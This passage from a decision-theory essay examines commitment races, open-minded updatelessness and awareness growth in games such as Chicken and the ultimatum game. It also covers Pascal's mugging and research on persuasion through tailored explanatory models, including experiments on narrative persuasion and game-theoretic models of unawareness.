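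People playing the ultimatum game for real money refuse more often than Yudkowsky's formula requires. He cites a study in which Responders accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers, so the Proposer's expected gain fell steeply as the offer got worse. He suggests that the extra refusals may make sense if some Responders are pushovers and the Proposer can't tell which. Likewise, if a fifth of drivers always yielded and predictors couldn't tell Alice apart from them, she would have to keep q below 0.875 instead of 0.9.

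An earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), describes a method that doesn't use chance. Two agents can cooperate over several rounds, and they get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent thinks that 12 each is fair, and the other thinks that it deserves 13 while its partner gets 11. If the first agent accepted that split, it would reward others for having self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other 11, because both do better than 8 and the other gets less than the 12 it would have got from the fair deal. Since nothing is drawn at random, it doesn't matter how well the other agent predicts. Alice can't do this in Chicken, where she can only yield or crash, but in a negotiation she could often find a deal that is a little worse for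 both sides than the fair one.

Random refusal is harder to use when the counterpart can try again. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends Yudkowsky's policy to threats and commitments in general, and its readers raise the problem of renewed offers. Suppose a Responder accepts $1 out of $10 about half the time, and after refusing will consider only a fair offer. A Proposer can open with $1 and offer $5 if she refuses. He then gets $9 half the time and $5 the other half, so he averages $7 and she averages $3. Samin suggests that she refuse every opening offer, explain her policy, and randomize only over the final offer. One reader replies that counterparts sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and that the Responder may not be able to tell when this is the case.

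Another reader of Samin's post questions whether the target of a threat is entitled to choose its policy first, since the target and the threatener each want to fix their own policy and make the other adapt. The calculations for Chicken assume that the normal predictor adapts to Alice. A predictor that had bound itself to dare before considering her policy would count as crazy, and she could not deter it by randomizing. However, binding itself this way would not benefit a predictor that expected to meet her, because with q just under 0.9, a predictor that always dares gets slightly less than −1.

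An agent can use Yudkowsky's policy only if it has thought of it. Suppose Alice has to divide some money with Bob and worries that negotiations will break down. She commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent, because the only alternative she can think of is to hold out for half and risk getting nothing. Bob foresees this and offers her barely more than 20 per cent. Given her beliefs about Bob, she would have preferred Yudkowsky's policy if she had known of it, and Bob would then have had reason to offer her half.

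A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment even after she learns of the better policy. She is unexploitable by Macé and colleagues' definition, because nobody can make her do worse by telling her something new, yet Bob takes nearly 80 per cent of the money. An open-minded Alice can switch if she learns of the policy before accepting Bob's offer and Bob foresees the change. Here awareness growth strengthens her position, and Bob would prefer it not to happen.

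## Does the race to commit return when agents can shape one another's awareness?

So far, Alice may or may not have known the share of crazy predictors, but nothing she did could change it. But if predictors know that she yields once crazy types are common enough, some of them have a reason to become crazy. Kokotajlo, who described the commitment race in 2019, raised this problem in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*. Clifton, who wrote that proposal with Macé and Kollin, defended the proposal.

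### Kokotajlo's objection

Ben Levinstein opens the exchange with an approving comment. As he understands open-mindedness, an agent never really binds its future self. Kokotajlo finds the idea of reconstructing a prior "fishy" because he isn't sure that the evidence an agent has gathered is distinct from what it has worked out by reasoning. Even if the two are distinct, he suspects that the race to commit will return through the reasoning.

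Macé and colleagues first consider whether his worry is about logic. An agent might become aware of a mathematical claim and learn its proof at the same moment, and would then have to decide what probability it should have given the claim before seeing the proof. They agree that nobody knows how to do this, but think it is a problem for every decision theory that needs such probabilities.

Kokotajlo's worry is strategic. Suppose all agents follow the policy that is best by their reconstructed priors, and revise those priors as they become aware of new strategies. One agent can commit to a "crazy" strategy that the others hadn't thought of and that punishes them unless they do what it wants. Once they find out, they revise their priors to include the strategy, perhaps with a high probability. They may then conclude that they should have committed to complying, and so comply. An agent that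 expects this has a reason to commit before the others do, so the commitment race returns.

Kokotajlo grants that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. If an agent has already allowed for a strategy, seeing someone use it won't change the agent's prior. He thinks this solves some of the problem but certainly not all of it.

### Is this any worse than full awareness?

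Clifton doesn't see why this kind of exploitability is objectionable. A fully aware Alice would yield to normal predictors too if she thought crazy ones were common enough, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off.

Kokotajlo answers that the same could be said of giving in to any threat. Suppose someone threatens an agent because they have discovered that it gives in to threats. If the agent had known from the beginning that the threat was coming, it would have wanted to give in, but it is still just as exploitable.

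In response, Clifton distinguishes being sure that the counterpart will dare from being aware that it might be crazy. Awareness alone isn't a reason to yield, because under EA-OMU Alice yields only when enough of her counterparts can't be deterred. Clifton asks whether Kokotajlo thinks an agent should never swerve, however likely crazy types are.

This answers the comparison with ordinary threats well, but it takes the probability of crazy types as given. In Kokotajlo's scenario, agents raise that probability by committing.

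The same gap affects Clifton's claim that counterparts have an incentive to make an open-minded agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know at the outset. The claim is plausible when a counterpart reveals a possibility that already existed. If a predictor binds itself to dare and lets Alice find out, she would have wanted to know. But she would have preferred that the predictor not bind itself, and it may have bound itself only because it expected her to yield when she found out.

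### Dagon's objection

Dagon, the reader who objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, has in mind an ordinary game of Chicken in which Alice is almost certain that she is moving first against a rational opponent. She should commit to daring, and being able to back out can only hurt her, because her opponent might commit in the meantime. If she thinks that her opponent may be irrational, she can assign that a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Dagon sees no need for a theory of how she should revise her policy later, because a Bayesian can't expect her probability of facing an irrational opponent to rise. If she did, that probability should already be higher.

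Macé and colleagues reply that crazy types need not be irrational, since some may prefer to dare whatever Alice does. Reserving some probability for hypotheses she hasn't thought of wouldn't determine what she should do when she thought of a specific one. She also doesn't expect her probability of crazy types to rise, because she has no such probability before she conceives of them.

These replies explain why a theory of awareness growth is needed. However, Dagon also remarks that "crazy" is interchangeable with "normal, who was able to commit first", and that what matters is the actual mix of opponents and how they react to Alice's strategy. This bears directly on Kokotajlo's objection, since Alice can't estimate p just by counting the predictors that have committed if some of them commit first because they expect her to yield.

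### Crazy types that Alice's own policy creates

This calculation, which comes from neither side of the exchange, shows how much the difference can matter. Alice must either always dare or yield to a predictor that dares, and she can't randomize. She studies the predictors on the road, finds that 20 per cent have bound themselves to dare, and concludes that p is 0.2. Always daring then seems to be worth −2 and yielding −1, so she yields.

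But suppose that only 5 per cent of predictors would have bound themselves whatever her policy was, and the other 15 per cent did so because they foresaw that she would yield. If the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, as before, a bound predictor gets 0 if she yields and −10 if she dares. An unbound predictor would swerve if she dared, and get −1. So the 15 per cent would not bind themselves if they foresaw that she would dare.

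If Alice's policy is always to dare, 95 per cent of predictors swerve and she crashes into the other 5 per cent, so her average payoff is −0.5. If she yields, every predictor dares and she gets −1. She should therefore dare. If an accurate count leads her to yield instead, she loses an extra 0.5 per encounter.

The 15 per cent have no effect on the correct comparison. They dare if she yields and swerve if she dares, so they are really normal predictors. The true value of p is 0.05, and EA-OMU recommends daring.

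Alice therefore needs a prior over how predictors would respond to each policy she might adopt. Counting how many predictors now behave in each way would mislead her, because their behavior partly reflects the policy they already expect from her.

Kokotajlo described a related difficulty in the discussion of his 2019 post. A reader had suggested that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to if it had thought of the situation in advance with its current intelligence. Kokotajlo asked how much of the agent's current knowledge to include in this hypothetical. An agent that knows threats are likely will commit to giving in, and others will bully it, but one that knows too little will make commitments that look stupid in hindsight. In the example, Alice should keep what she knows about the 5 per cent and disregard that the other 15 per cent have bound themselves.

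When she does this and predictors foresee it, the 15 per cent lose their reason to commit. A reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes a similar point about agents that punish others for having learned something. The commenter argues that such an agent must itself lose something by punishing, because its behavior wouldn't be perverse if it gained. By that standard, a predictor that binds itself against a yielding driver isn't perverse, because it gains when the driver yields. If the driver dared instead, the predictor would lose 9 by binding itself.

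### How could Alice tell the types apart?

Alice needs only a rough idea of what the bound predictors would have done if she had adopted a different policy. If 20 per cent of predictors have bound themselves, her best policy depends on whether more or less than half of those would have done so regardless.

| Share of the bound predictors that would dare whatever her policy was | Always dare | Yield to a daring predictor |
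| --- | --- | --- |
| All (20% of all predictors) | −2 | −1 |
| Half (10%) | −1 | −1 |
| A quarter (5%) | −0.5 | −1 |
| None | 0 | −1 |

The most direct evidence would come from drivers who are known to always dare. Only predictors that can't be deterred would dare against them, so those drivers' crash rate would estimate p. But if most drivers yield, there may be few such drivers. Alice could also try daring herself, though a short trial might mislead her. Predictors that had committed to daring while she was still yielding would still dare, and she would mistake them for crazy ones.

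Asking the predictors is unlikely to help Alice, because those in the 15 per cent want her to think they belong to the 5 per cent. A bargaining partner that has adopted proportional division because it gains from doing so can defend the principle in the same words as a sincere believer. If Alice could read her partner's reasoning, she might see whether its commitment depended on a prediction about her, but a partner that wanted to exploit her would have reason to hide that reasoning.

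Alice could instead look at where the predictors came from. One possible origin is an evolutionary process that produces a preference for crashing, for which Macé and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Abreu and Sethi. A predictor with this preference will dare whatever Alice does, but a preference for daring spreads more easily where drivers yield. Even the number of truly crazy predictors may therefore depend on what drivers have done in the past.

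The calculation also assumes that the 15 per cent foresee her policy correctly. Any who wrongly expect her to yield will commit to daring, and she will crash into them. They count as crazy, since her policy failed to deter them. If more than a third of the 15 per cent make this mistake, over 10 per cent of all predictors will dare against her, and she does better by yielding.

### Commitments that Alice can't undo

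Kokotajlo's objection is weakest when predictors choose whether to commit after foreseeing Alice's policy. If she counts them by how they respond, they gain nothing by committing, and the race doesn't start. Macé describes the same order in problems with a perfect predictor, where the agent is the leader, who fixes a policy, and the predictor is the follower, who observes it and makes its best reply.

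The objection is much stronger when the predictor commits without waiting to see what Alice herself will do. Suppose that the 15 per cent bound themselves because they expected drivers in general to yield, and that they can't undo it for her, so to her they are now crazy. If she alone switches to daring, she crashes into 20 per cent of predictors and gets −2 on average, so she should yield. Yet if the predictors had expected all drivers to dare, only 5 per cent of them would have bound themselves, and each driver would have got −0.5 instead of −1.

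Each driver does best by yielding, given what the others do, but when they all yield, they make it worthwhile for predictors to commit. If the other drivers reason exactly as Alice does, she might treat her choice as deciding what they all do. Even then, the result depends on how early predictors can foresee that choice. If the 15 per cent have already committed, drivers who switch to daring lose an extra 1 per encounter until those predictors are gone, and gain 0.5 per encounter afterwards. Switching is worthwhile only if the drivers have more than twice as many encounters after those predictors are gone as they have between the switch and then.

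This part of the objection survives Clifton's reply. A counterpart can still gain by committing early and letting others find out, if its commitment no longer depends on their response or if they can't tell whether it does. Open-mindedness doesn't determine who gets to be the leader. Kokotajlo similarly says that agents need time to build up hypotheses and coherent priors, so one agent can be ahead of another in its reasoning even if neither ever updates on empirical evidence. He does find it plausible that EA-OMU is at least better than choosing the act with the best consequences at each moment.

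A counterpart may also have more ways to influence Alice than the Chicken example suggests. Clifton later explained that an open-minded agent was always meant to also revise its prior after philosophical reflection on how to set priors. The counterpart could then affect Alice's policy by changing her mind about how to assign probabilities, even if she had already thought of every type of predictor.

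In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo, Clifton had considered an agent that commits to a bargaining protocol but may depart from it if a counterpart's reasons convince its "deliberation module", a trusted part of the agent that generates and scrutinizes arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea but said the module must be neither a coward nor a bully. He wanted it to reason about universal principles and Schelling points (solutions each party can expect the other to pick without discussion), and not about which choice has the best expected outcome by its current beliefs. This would protect Alice from a predictor that committed in order to change her calculation. However, if many predictors can't be deterred, a module that ignores expected outcomes might lead her to crash into them.

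Under EA-OMU, an agent can have reason to stop being open-minded. Martín Soto later argued that agents have to trade off learning more against strategic advantage. Clifton replies that an agent may become aware of specific reasons why continuing to revise would be harmful, such as that others might punish it for doing so. If those reasons are strong enough, the agent should stop by its own criterion. If it knows of no such reason, he thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good.

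Alice would have such a reason once she realised that predictors were binding themselves because she yields. She could then commit to daring, which would deter any predictor that had not yet bound itself. To get the full benefit, she would have to realise this before the predictors bound themselves, so she would again be under pressure to commit early, while she may still be unaware of much else that matters.

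## What can a counterpart achieve with an invented hypothesis?

In every example so far, the crazy predictors that Alice thought of really existed. A counterpart can also describe a kind that doesn't exist. Suppose every predictor on the road is normal, so always daring would get Alice 0 each time. Before their game, one predictor falsely tells her that some predictors enjoy crashing and will dare whatever she does. If Alice decides that this idea deserved a prior above 1/10, she yields under EA-OMU and loses 1 to every predictor she meets.

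This can count as exploitation under Macé and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require the new hypothesis to be true. This time, though, yielding doesn't prevent any crashes, so nothing makes up for what Alice loses to normal predictors.

Mentioning an invented hypothesis can make Alice revise her policy even if she doesn't treat the remark as evidence for it, because her open-minded prior still gives the new hypothesis some probability. How much she loses depends on how she sets that probability. A predictor that can foresee her policy can also foresee how she would respond to each hypothesis it might invent, and choose one that makes her yield.

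### Adding variants

Suppose Alice follows the principle of indifference. If the counterpart describes k variants of the crazy type, she has k + 1 hypotheses, including the normal predictor, and the crazy ones together get k/(k + 1) of the prior. If the counterpart describes only one variant, it gets 1/2, which is enough to make her yield if she can't randomize.

If the agent can randomize, she yields for certain only when p is above 10/19, or about 0.53, so one variant doesn't raise p quite high enough. Two variants raise it to 2/3. Randomizing is then worth about −1.27 and yielding is worth −1, so she does better to yield. To add the second variant, the counterpart needs one more sentence, perhaps that some predictors dare because their steering has locked.

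Alice could respond by splitting the normal type into variants too, such as predictors that swerve out of fear and predictors that swerve to avoid damaging their cars. She would need nine of these for every crazy variant to keep p at 1/10, so her policy would depend on how many variants she and her counterpart could each invent.

It makes more sense to treat the variants as what Steele and Stefánsson call a refinement. Locked steering and a love of crashing are two reasons for the same behavior, so they should share one prior. Grouping hypotheses by behavior works well in Chicken, where Alice only cares whether she can deter the predictor. It is harder in bargaining, where a partner committed to taking 60 per cent behaves differently from one committed to taking 61 per cent, and she has to decide whether they are one hypothesis or two. Grouping also doesn't protect her from the first variant,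 which gets a prior of 1/2 under indifference however she groups the rest.

### Keeping the old ratios

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability Alice should give a new hypothesis, and that probability can decide her policy. Suppose she had been 80 per cent sure that the predictor would swerve early and 20 per cent sure that it would swerve at the last moment. If she gives the invented type 5 per cent, the others fall to 76 and 19 per cent. If she gives it 60 per cent, they fall to 32 and 8 per cent. The ratio between the original two is four to one in both cases, but she dares in the first and yields in the second. She needs some other way to choose the new hypothesis's probability, and the counterpart can try to influence that choice.

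Even small probabilities for new hypotheses can add up. Suppose Alice gives each new hypothesis 5 per cent and scales down everything else in proportion. After two invented variants, the crazy types together have 9.75 per cent. After three, they have 14.3 per cent, and she yields. If she can randomize, the counterpart needs fifteen variants instead of three.

She could prevent this by fixing in advance the total share available to hypotheses she hasn't thought of, as in the catch-all schemes that Sterkenburg and de Heide examine. If the total is 5 per cent and every new hypothesis has to draw on it, no number of variants can push the crazy types above 5 per cent. But the cap also applies to true hypotheses. If 20 per cent of predictors really were crazy, she would keep daring and lose 2 on average instead of 1.

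### Raising the stakes

The threshold is 1/10 because a crash gives Alice a payoff of −10. The counterpart can change this payoff too, by claiming that the crazy type carries explosives and that crashing into it would give her −L. Always daring is then worth −pL and yielding is still worth −1, so she yields if p is above 1/L. A larger L lowers this threshold, so a story about a worse crash can be less plausible and still make her yield.

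Randomizing helps Alice unless p is too high. If she yields with probability just under 0.9, normal predictors still swerve, because the invented explosives don't change what those predictors would lose in a crash. But against the invented type she would expect to lose about 0.9 + 0.1L, so she does better to yield for certain if p is above 10/(L + 9).

| Claimed cost of a crash (L) | Alice yields if p is above (no randomizing) | Alice always yields if p is above (randomizing allowed) |
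| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

For large L, randomizing raises the threshold about tenfold, but the counterpart can offset this by claiming a figure ten times larger. The cap of 5 per cent fails in the same way. It protects Alice from any number of variants when the loss from a crash is 10, but the counterpart can defeat it by inventing a crash with a loss above 20, or above 191 if she randomizes.

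This is the structure of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in 2007. A stranger asks a woman for five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people if she refuses. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But if she multiplies the number of deaths by her probability that he is telling the truth, the result can still be enormous, and if the result is small, he could have named a larger number. In a version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by raising the repayment he promises until it outweighs Pascal's doubts.

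Alice is worse off than the target who hands over five dollars once, because she adopts a policy of yielding. Every later predictor that foresees this can exploit her without repeating the story.

### Bounded utilities and shrinking priors

A common response to the puzzle is to deny that losses can grow without limit. If nothing could be worse for Alice than losing 1,000, then a single hypothesis with a prior below 1/1,000 can't make her yield, whatever threat it describes. But the counterpart can ask for less. If the concession lowers her payoff by only 0.01, a prior above 1/100,000 is enough, and the counterpart can repeat the request. It can also invent many high-stakes variants. Twenty hypotheses with a prior of 1/10,000 each have a total prior of 1/500, which is above her threshold of 1/1,000.

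The bound also has to match what Alice cares about. Suppose she would mind losing 100,000 a hundred times as much as losing 1,000, but calculates as if the two were equally bad. If she faces a real 1-in-5,000 chance of losing 100,000, she calculates an expected loss of 0.2 and dares, although the expected loss by her own values is 20. A bound suits an agent whose concern for larger losses levels off. Any other agent that adopts one as a defense will sometimes ignore dangers it has good reason to avoid.

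Alice could instead assign a lower prior p to hypotheses with a larger claimed loss L. Whether this protects her depends on how fast p falls as L grows. If p is 0.5/L, her expected loss from daring is 0.5 whatever the counterpart claims, so no single claim can make her yield. If p falls more slowly, say as 0.1/√L, her expected loss is 0.1√L, and any claimed loss above 100 makes her yield.

A few symbols can describe a number far larger than anyone could count to, so a claim about a vast loss may be hardly more complex than a claim about a modest one. As Yudkowsky pointed out when he posed Pascal's mugging, giving simpler hypotheses more weight therefore doesn't make the prior fall fast enough to offset the size of the claimed loss.

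A counterpart can defeat even a prior of 0.5/L by making several claims. Stories about crashes with losses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 each add 0.5 to Alice's expected loss, for a total of 1.5, and she yields. To withstand longer lists, she needs a prior that falls faster than 1/L, and she has to group similar claims so that the counterpart can't list losses of 100, 101 and 102 separately. If she uses one hypothesis for each power of ten from 10 upwards and gives each a prior of 5/L², her total expected loss stays below 0.56 however long the list is.

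She has some reason to assign lower priors to predictors that can do more damage, since they may well be rarer. But she has no reason to think that they become rarer fast enough to keep her safe. Suppose one predictor in 500 really carries explosives that would reduce her payoff by 1,000. Always daring loses her 2 on average and yielding loses her 1, yet with a prior of 5/1,000,000 she dares. Like UE-OMU, a steeply falling prior protects her from invented dangers by making her neglect some real ones.

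### Stories that fit the past

Alice might instead judge a new hypothesis by how well it explains what she has already seen. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses a receiver who does this. She has a prior over the possible states of the world and a model of how likely the observed data were in each state. A persuader, who can't change the data or the prior, proposes another model. The receiver adopts it if it makes the data at least as probable overall as her own model did, and then updates by Bayes' rule. She doesn't consider why the persuader chose it.

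In one example, an investor thinks that 20 per cent of actively managed funds are good. He believes that a good fund has a 75 per cent chance of high returns and a bad one has a 25 per cent chance, so a randomly chosen fund has a 35 per cent chance. When he sees that a fund had high returns last year, he thinks it 43 per cent likely to be good, which is below the 50 per cent at which he would invest.

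A broker who wants an investor to buy into a fund might claim that only good funds ever have high returns. High returns would then have had just a 20 per cent chance. His own model gives them a 35 per cent chance, so he rejects the claim. Her best option is to say that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75 per cent of the time. This also gives high returns a 35 per cent chance, so he accepts it. He now thinks the fund is 57 per cent likely to be good, and he invests.

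The limit on what the broker can achieve follows from Bayes' rule. Under the model she proposes,

P(state | data) = P(state) × P(data | state) / P(data).

The persuader can't change the receiver's prior, P(state), and P(data | state) can't exceed 1. The receiver will reject her model unless it makes P(data) at least as high as his own model does. So his new probability for any state can't exceed his prior for it divided by the probability that his own model gave the data. For the fund, this limit is 0.20/0.35, or 57 per cent. If he is willing to consider every possible model, she can move him to any set of probabilities within these limits.

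The limit is looser the worse the receiver's own model explains the data. Suppose the fund had very high returns, and the investor's own model gave these a 7 per cent chance. The limit is then 0.20/0.07, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out, and the broker can convince him that the fund is certain to be good.

The same calculation applies to Alice if she uses past data to set her prior. Suppose that before fixing her policy she sees a record of last week's games, and that she gives a 2 per cent probability to every predictor on her road being crazy. If the record had a probability of 0.5 under her own model, no story can raise the 2 per cent above 4 per cent. If it had a probability of 0.2, a story can raise the 2 per cent to the threshold of 10 per cent, and if it had a probability of 0.02 or less, a story can make her certain.

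An Alice who has never conceived of crazy predictors assigns zero probability to a dare, so once she sees one, any story in which a dare was possible fits better than her own view. She also has no prior on the new type to limit what a persuader can make her believe. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who can propose both the prior and the model can produce any belief in a receiver who is willing to consider every such proposal. In Chicken, the counterpart can cause the surprise by daring and then offer an explanation for it.

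EA-OMU gives Alice some protection, because she has to set the dare aside when she chooses her open-minded prior. This may be hard for a hypothesis she heard of only as an explanation for the dare. If she gives it a high prior because it explains the dare well, she has in effect updated on the dare.

Hearing the truth doesn't necessarily protect a receiver either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that the chance of success never changed, and who initially thought every value equally likely, gives the next startup a 57 per cent chance. A persuader tells her that something changed after the second failure and that only the last three startups count, which raises the figure to 80 per cent. The record is more probable under his story (8.3 per cent) than if nothing changed (1.7 per cent),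 so she adopts his story even if it is false and she has also heard the true explanation. His story fits better because he chose where to divide the record after seeing it.

Rival persuaders tend to move the receiver back towards her prior, because the stories that fit the data best make the data look unsurprising, which leaves her little to learn from it. That would help Alice if her prior was sound. She could also demand a better fit from anyone who stands to gain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this demand still leaves room for misleading stories and tends to make the receiver less responsive to data in general, so it can backfire.

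The persuader doesn't even need to know what the receiver will see. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who supplies several models in advance and lets the receiver adopt whichever turns out to fit. Suppose that Alice, playing Chicken, will fix her policy after hearing whether the predictor revs its engine. She thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the predictor is crazy, and that predictors of either type rev half the time. One person tells her that crazy predictors always rev, while normal ones rev 46 per cent of the time. Another tells her that crazy predictors never rev, while normal ones stay quiet 46 per cent of the time.

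The story in which crazy predictors always rev gives revving a probability of about 0.503, just above the 0.5 from her own model. If the engine revs, she adopts that story, and her probability for the crazy type rises to 16 per cent. If the engine stays quiet, she adopts the other story and also ends up at 16 per cent. Either way she passes the threshold and yields. A Bayesian with a single prior could never expect both revving and silence to make her more suspicious.

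### Experiments on persuasion by stories

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory on people. An adviser and an investor both saw ten years of results from an invented company, with each year either a success or a failure. Both knew that the company had changed its CEO once and that its chance of success could have changed only then. The investor estimated the current chance and was more likely to win a bonus if the estimate was closer. A third of the advisers did best if the estimate was accurate, a third if it was high and a third if it was low, and investors didn't know which kind they had. The adviser sent the investor a story that gave a year for the change and the chance of success before and after it.

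In one version, with 360 participants, the advisers knew the true figures. In another, with 360 new participants, the advisers knew no more than the investors did, and the investors knew this. In both versions, investors gave higher estimates when their adviser wanted a high one than when their adviser wanted a low one. The advisers in the second version could influence investors only by interpreting data that both could see.

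Advisers also took care to make their stories fit the data. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current chance of success and understated the earlier one. For instance, they could move the date of the CEO change in their story to credit more of the good years to the new CEO.

The second group of participants then played five rounds in which investors chose between the human adviser's story and one from a computer. In the first round the computer told the truth, and investors still preferred the human's story 49 per cent of the time. A third of the advisers wanted investors to be accurate, so this figure is not a rate of deception. In the other four rounds, the computer always gave the true current chance, but Barron and Fries varied how well the rest of its story fitted the record. When it fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story.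 The record and the computer's claim about the current chance were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the supporting details. The effect is clear but modest, and investors' choices were also quite noisy.

Barron and Fries tested three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 participants. They told investors what their adviser stood to gain, asked them to work out their own explanation before hearing the adviser's, or hid the company's record from the adviser. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. The adviser knew the true figures in all three cases, so investors had some reason to listen. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up that tests the first two measures, using a design based on the version where advisers know no more than investors.

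Other experiments support the assumption that people choose one explanation and drop the rest. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, measured how much weight participants gave to competing explanations of the same data. The most common rule was to give full weight to the explanation that fitted best. Some participants spread their weight across explanations, as a Bayesian would, but often with systematic biases. These biases frequently made them more certain of a state whatever the data were, as happens to Alice with the engine.

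The investors in Barron and Fries's experiments already knew what kinds of story were possible, though they were uncertain about the year of the change and the chances of success. Because they weren't unaware of anything, the results are evidence about how people judge explanations from interested parties, and only indirectly about awareness growth. By Schwartzstein and Sunderam's reasoning, a person who had never conceived of the new explanation should be easier to persuade, because she has no prior to limit how far her beliefs shift.

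### Strange hypotheses that nobody proposed

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory (UDT), gives a reason to doubt that Alice could avoid all this by starting with a prior so broad that no counterpart could tell her anything new. Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's.

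The agent is in fact on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100 in Counterfactual Mugging. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 on Earth. The agent's prior treats the two worlds as equally likely, so refusing is the best policy if the lizards in the other world offer more than $4,950 for it. The agent then refuses, even though it now knows that it is on Earth and will never collect the reward.

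Demski's 50 per cent keeps the example simple, but a much smaller probability would also work. At one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $4.95 billion. The arithmetic is the same as for inflated stakes, except that nobody is inflating them. Demski observes that agents need broad priors to learn, and that the usual choices give many bizarre worlds a non-negligible probability. One such choice is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and favours the simpler ones.

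In Chicken, Alice's prior might include lizards who will heavily fine any driver whose policy is always to dare. If the probability of these lizards times the fine is more than about 1, she yields. A normal predictor that foresees this can dare without telling her anything. Because her awareness never grows, this isn't exploitation by Macé and colleagues' definition. She could scrutinize everything her counterparts said to her and still lose 1 every time.

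A broad prior will probably also include lizards who reward drivers for daring. The two kinds cancel out only if probability times payoff is about the same for both, and the prior doesn't ensure this.

Demski imagines a critic who replies that an agent whose prior takes Lizard World seriously has a good reason to act on it, and that the agent would lose value by its own judgment if it ignored the lizards. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior may not be a good one, because the agent may still be working out which prior it endorses. This is part of Demski's case for letting an updateless agent revise its prior.

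Another remedy would keep the prior fixed but limit how much one possible world can reward or punish what the agent does in another. The critic objects that the limit may not hold in reality, in which case the agent would be deluding itself. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule out Lizard Worlds. Demski also suggests treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain, in which one that demands too much influence over the agent's policy gets less weight. Lizard World might then count as "too greedy". Nobody has yet worked this out in detail. The bargaining approach would resemble a prior that shrinks as the claimed stakes grow, and Alice would again have to decide how fast.

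## How does game theory model players who reveal possibilities to one another?

Chicken contains only one awareness event, so three histories were enough to describe how Alice's view of the game could change. In other games, several players may each know of moves that the others have missed, hold beliefs about who knows what, and choose when to speak. Economists have developed general models of such games, which also show what a player can infer from being told something.

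### An option Ben hasn't heard of and an option he can't reach

A game tree shows who moves when, what each player can do and what everybody gets at the end. A player can't choose an action he has never thought of, but cutting that branch off the tree is the wrong way to model his unawareness. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) show why in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, using the battle of the sexes, a standard game about two people who want to spend an evening together but like different concerts.

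The players are Ann and Ben. Between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky. There is also a Mozart concert, which Ben likes best even if he has to go alone. Each cell of the table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben goes to Bach | Ben goes to Stravinsky | Ben goes to Mozart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann goes to Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
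| Ann goes to Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

If Ben can go to the Mozart concert, he will, because his payoff there is at least 4 and his payoff at the other concerts is never more than 3. Ann then does best to join him, which gives her a payoff of 2.

Suppose Ben knows about the Mozart concert but can get there only if Ann lends him her car. If she doesn't lend it, he can reason that she has passed up a payoff of 2. Stravinsky would get her 1 at most, so she must be going to Bach, hoping to get 3. He goes to Bach too. Ann foresees this, keeps the car and gets 3. Game theorists call Ben's reasoning forward induction, which means working out what a player will do next from what she has already given up.

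Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but Ben hasn't heard of it. If Ann tells him, they both go and she gets 2. If she keeps quiet, he must choose between Bach and Stravinsky, just as he did without the car. But this time he doesn't know that she has given up the Mozart concert, so he can't tell which of the other two she will attend, and either is a reasonable choice for him.

Keeping quiet is therefore a gamble for Ann. If she thinks Ben will pick Bach with probability b, going to Bach gets her 3b on average, while telling him about Mozart gets her 2. She gains by telling him if b is below 2/3. At b = 1/2, for example, silence is worth only 1.5. (In their proof, Heifetz and colleagues use cutoffs of 1/4 and 3/4, but these only compare Bach with Stravinsky and leave out the 2 that Ann can get by telling him. Their conclusion that either telling or silence can be rational still holds.)

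Ben always gains from hearing about the Mozart concert, where he gets 6. If Ann keeps quiet and goes to Bach, he gets at most 1. So telling him doesn't exploit him, although Ann does better to keep quiet if b is above 2/3.

If we cut the Mozart branch, we can't tell these two situations apart. Ben can't get to Mozart in either, but Ann is sure of 3 when he knows what she has refused him, and has to choose between 2 and a gamble when he doesn't.

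### Why zero probability is not enough

We could instead keep the branch and suppose that the unaware player gives it probability zero. Heifetz and colleagues reject this too, using the example of a decision maker who chooses between two policies on an expert's advice. Each policy is right in one state of the world, and both lose 1 if she picks the wrong one. The expert sees the state and recommends a policy. He loses another 10 if he makes a false recommendation, so he has no reason to make one.

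Suppose the decision maker gives the second state zero probability, and the expert recommends the second policy. She can explain this only if the second state has occurred, so she takes his advice. But if she has never conceived of the second state, she can't think of any circumstance in which the second policy would be better. She concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally and keeps the first policy.

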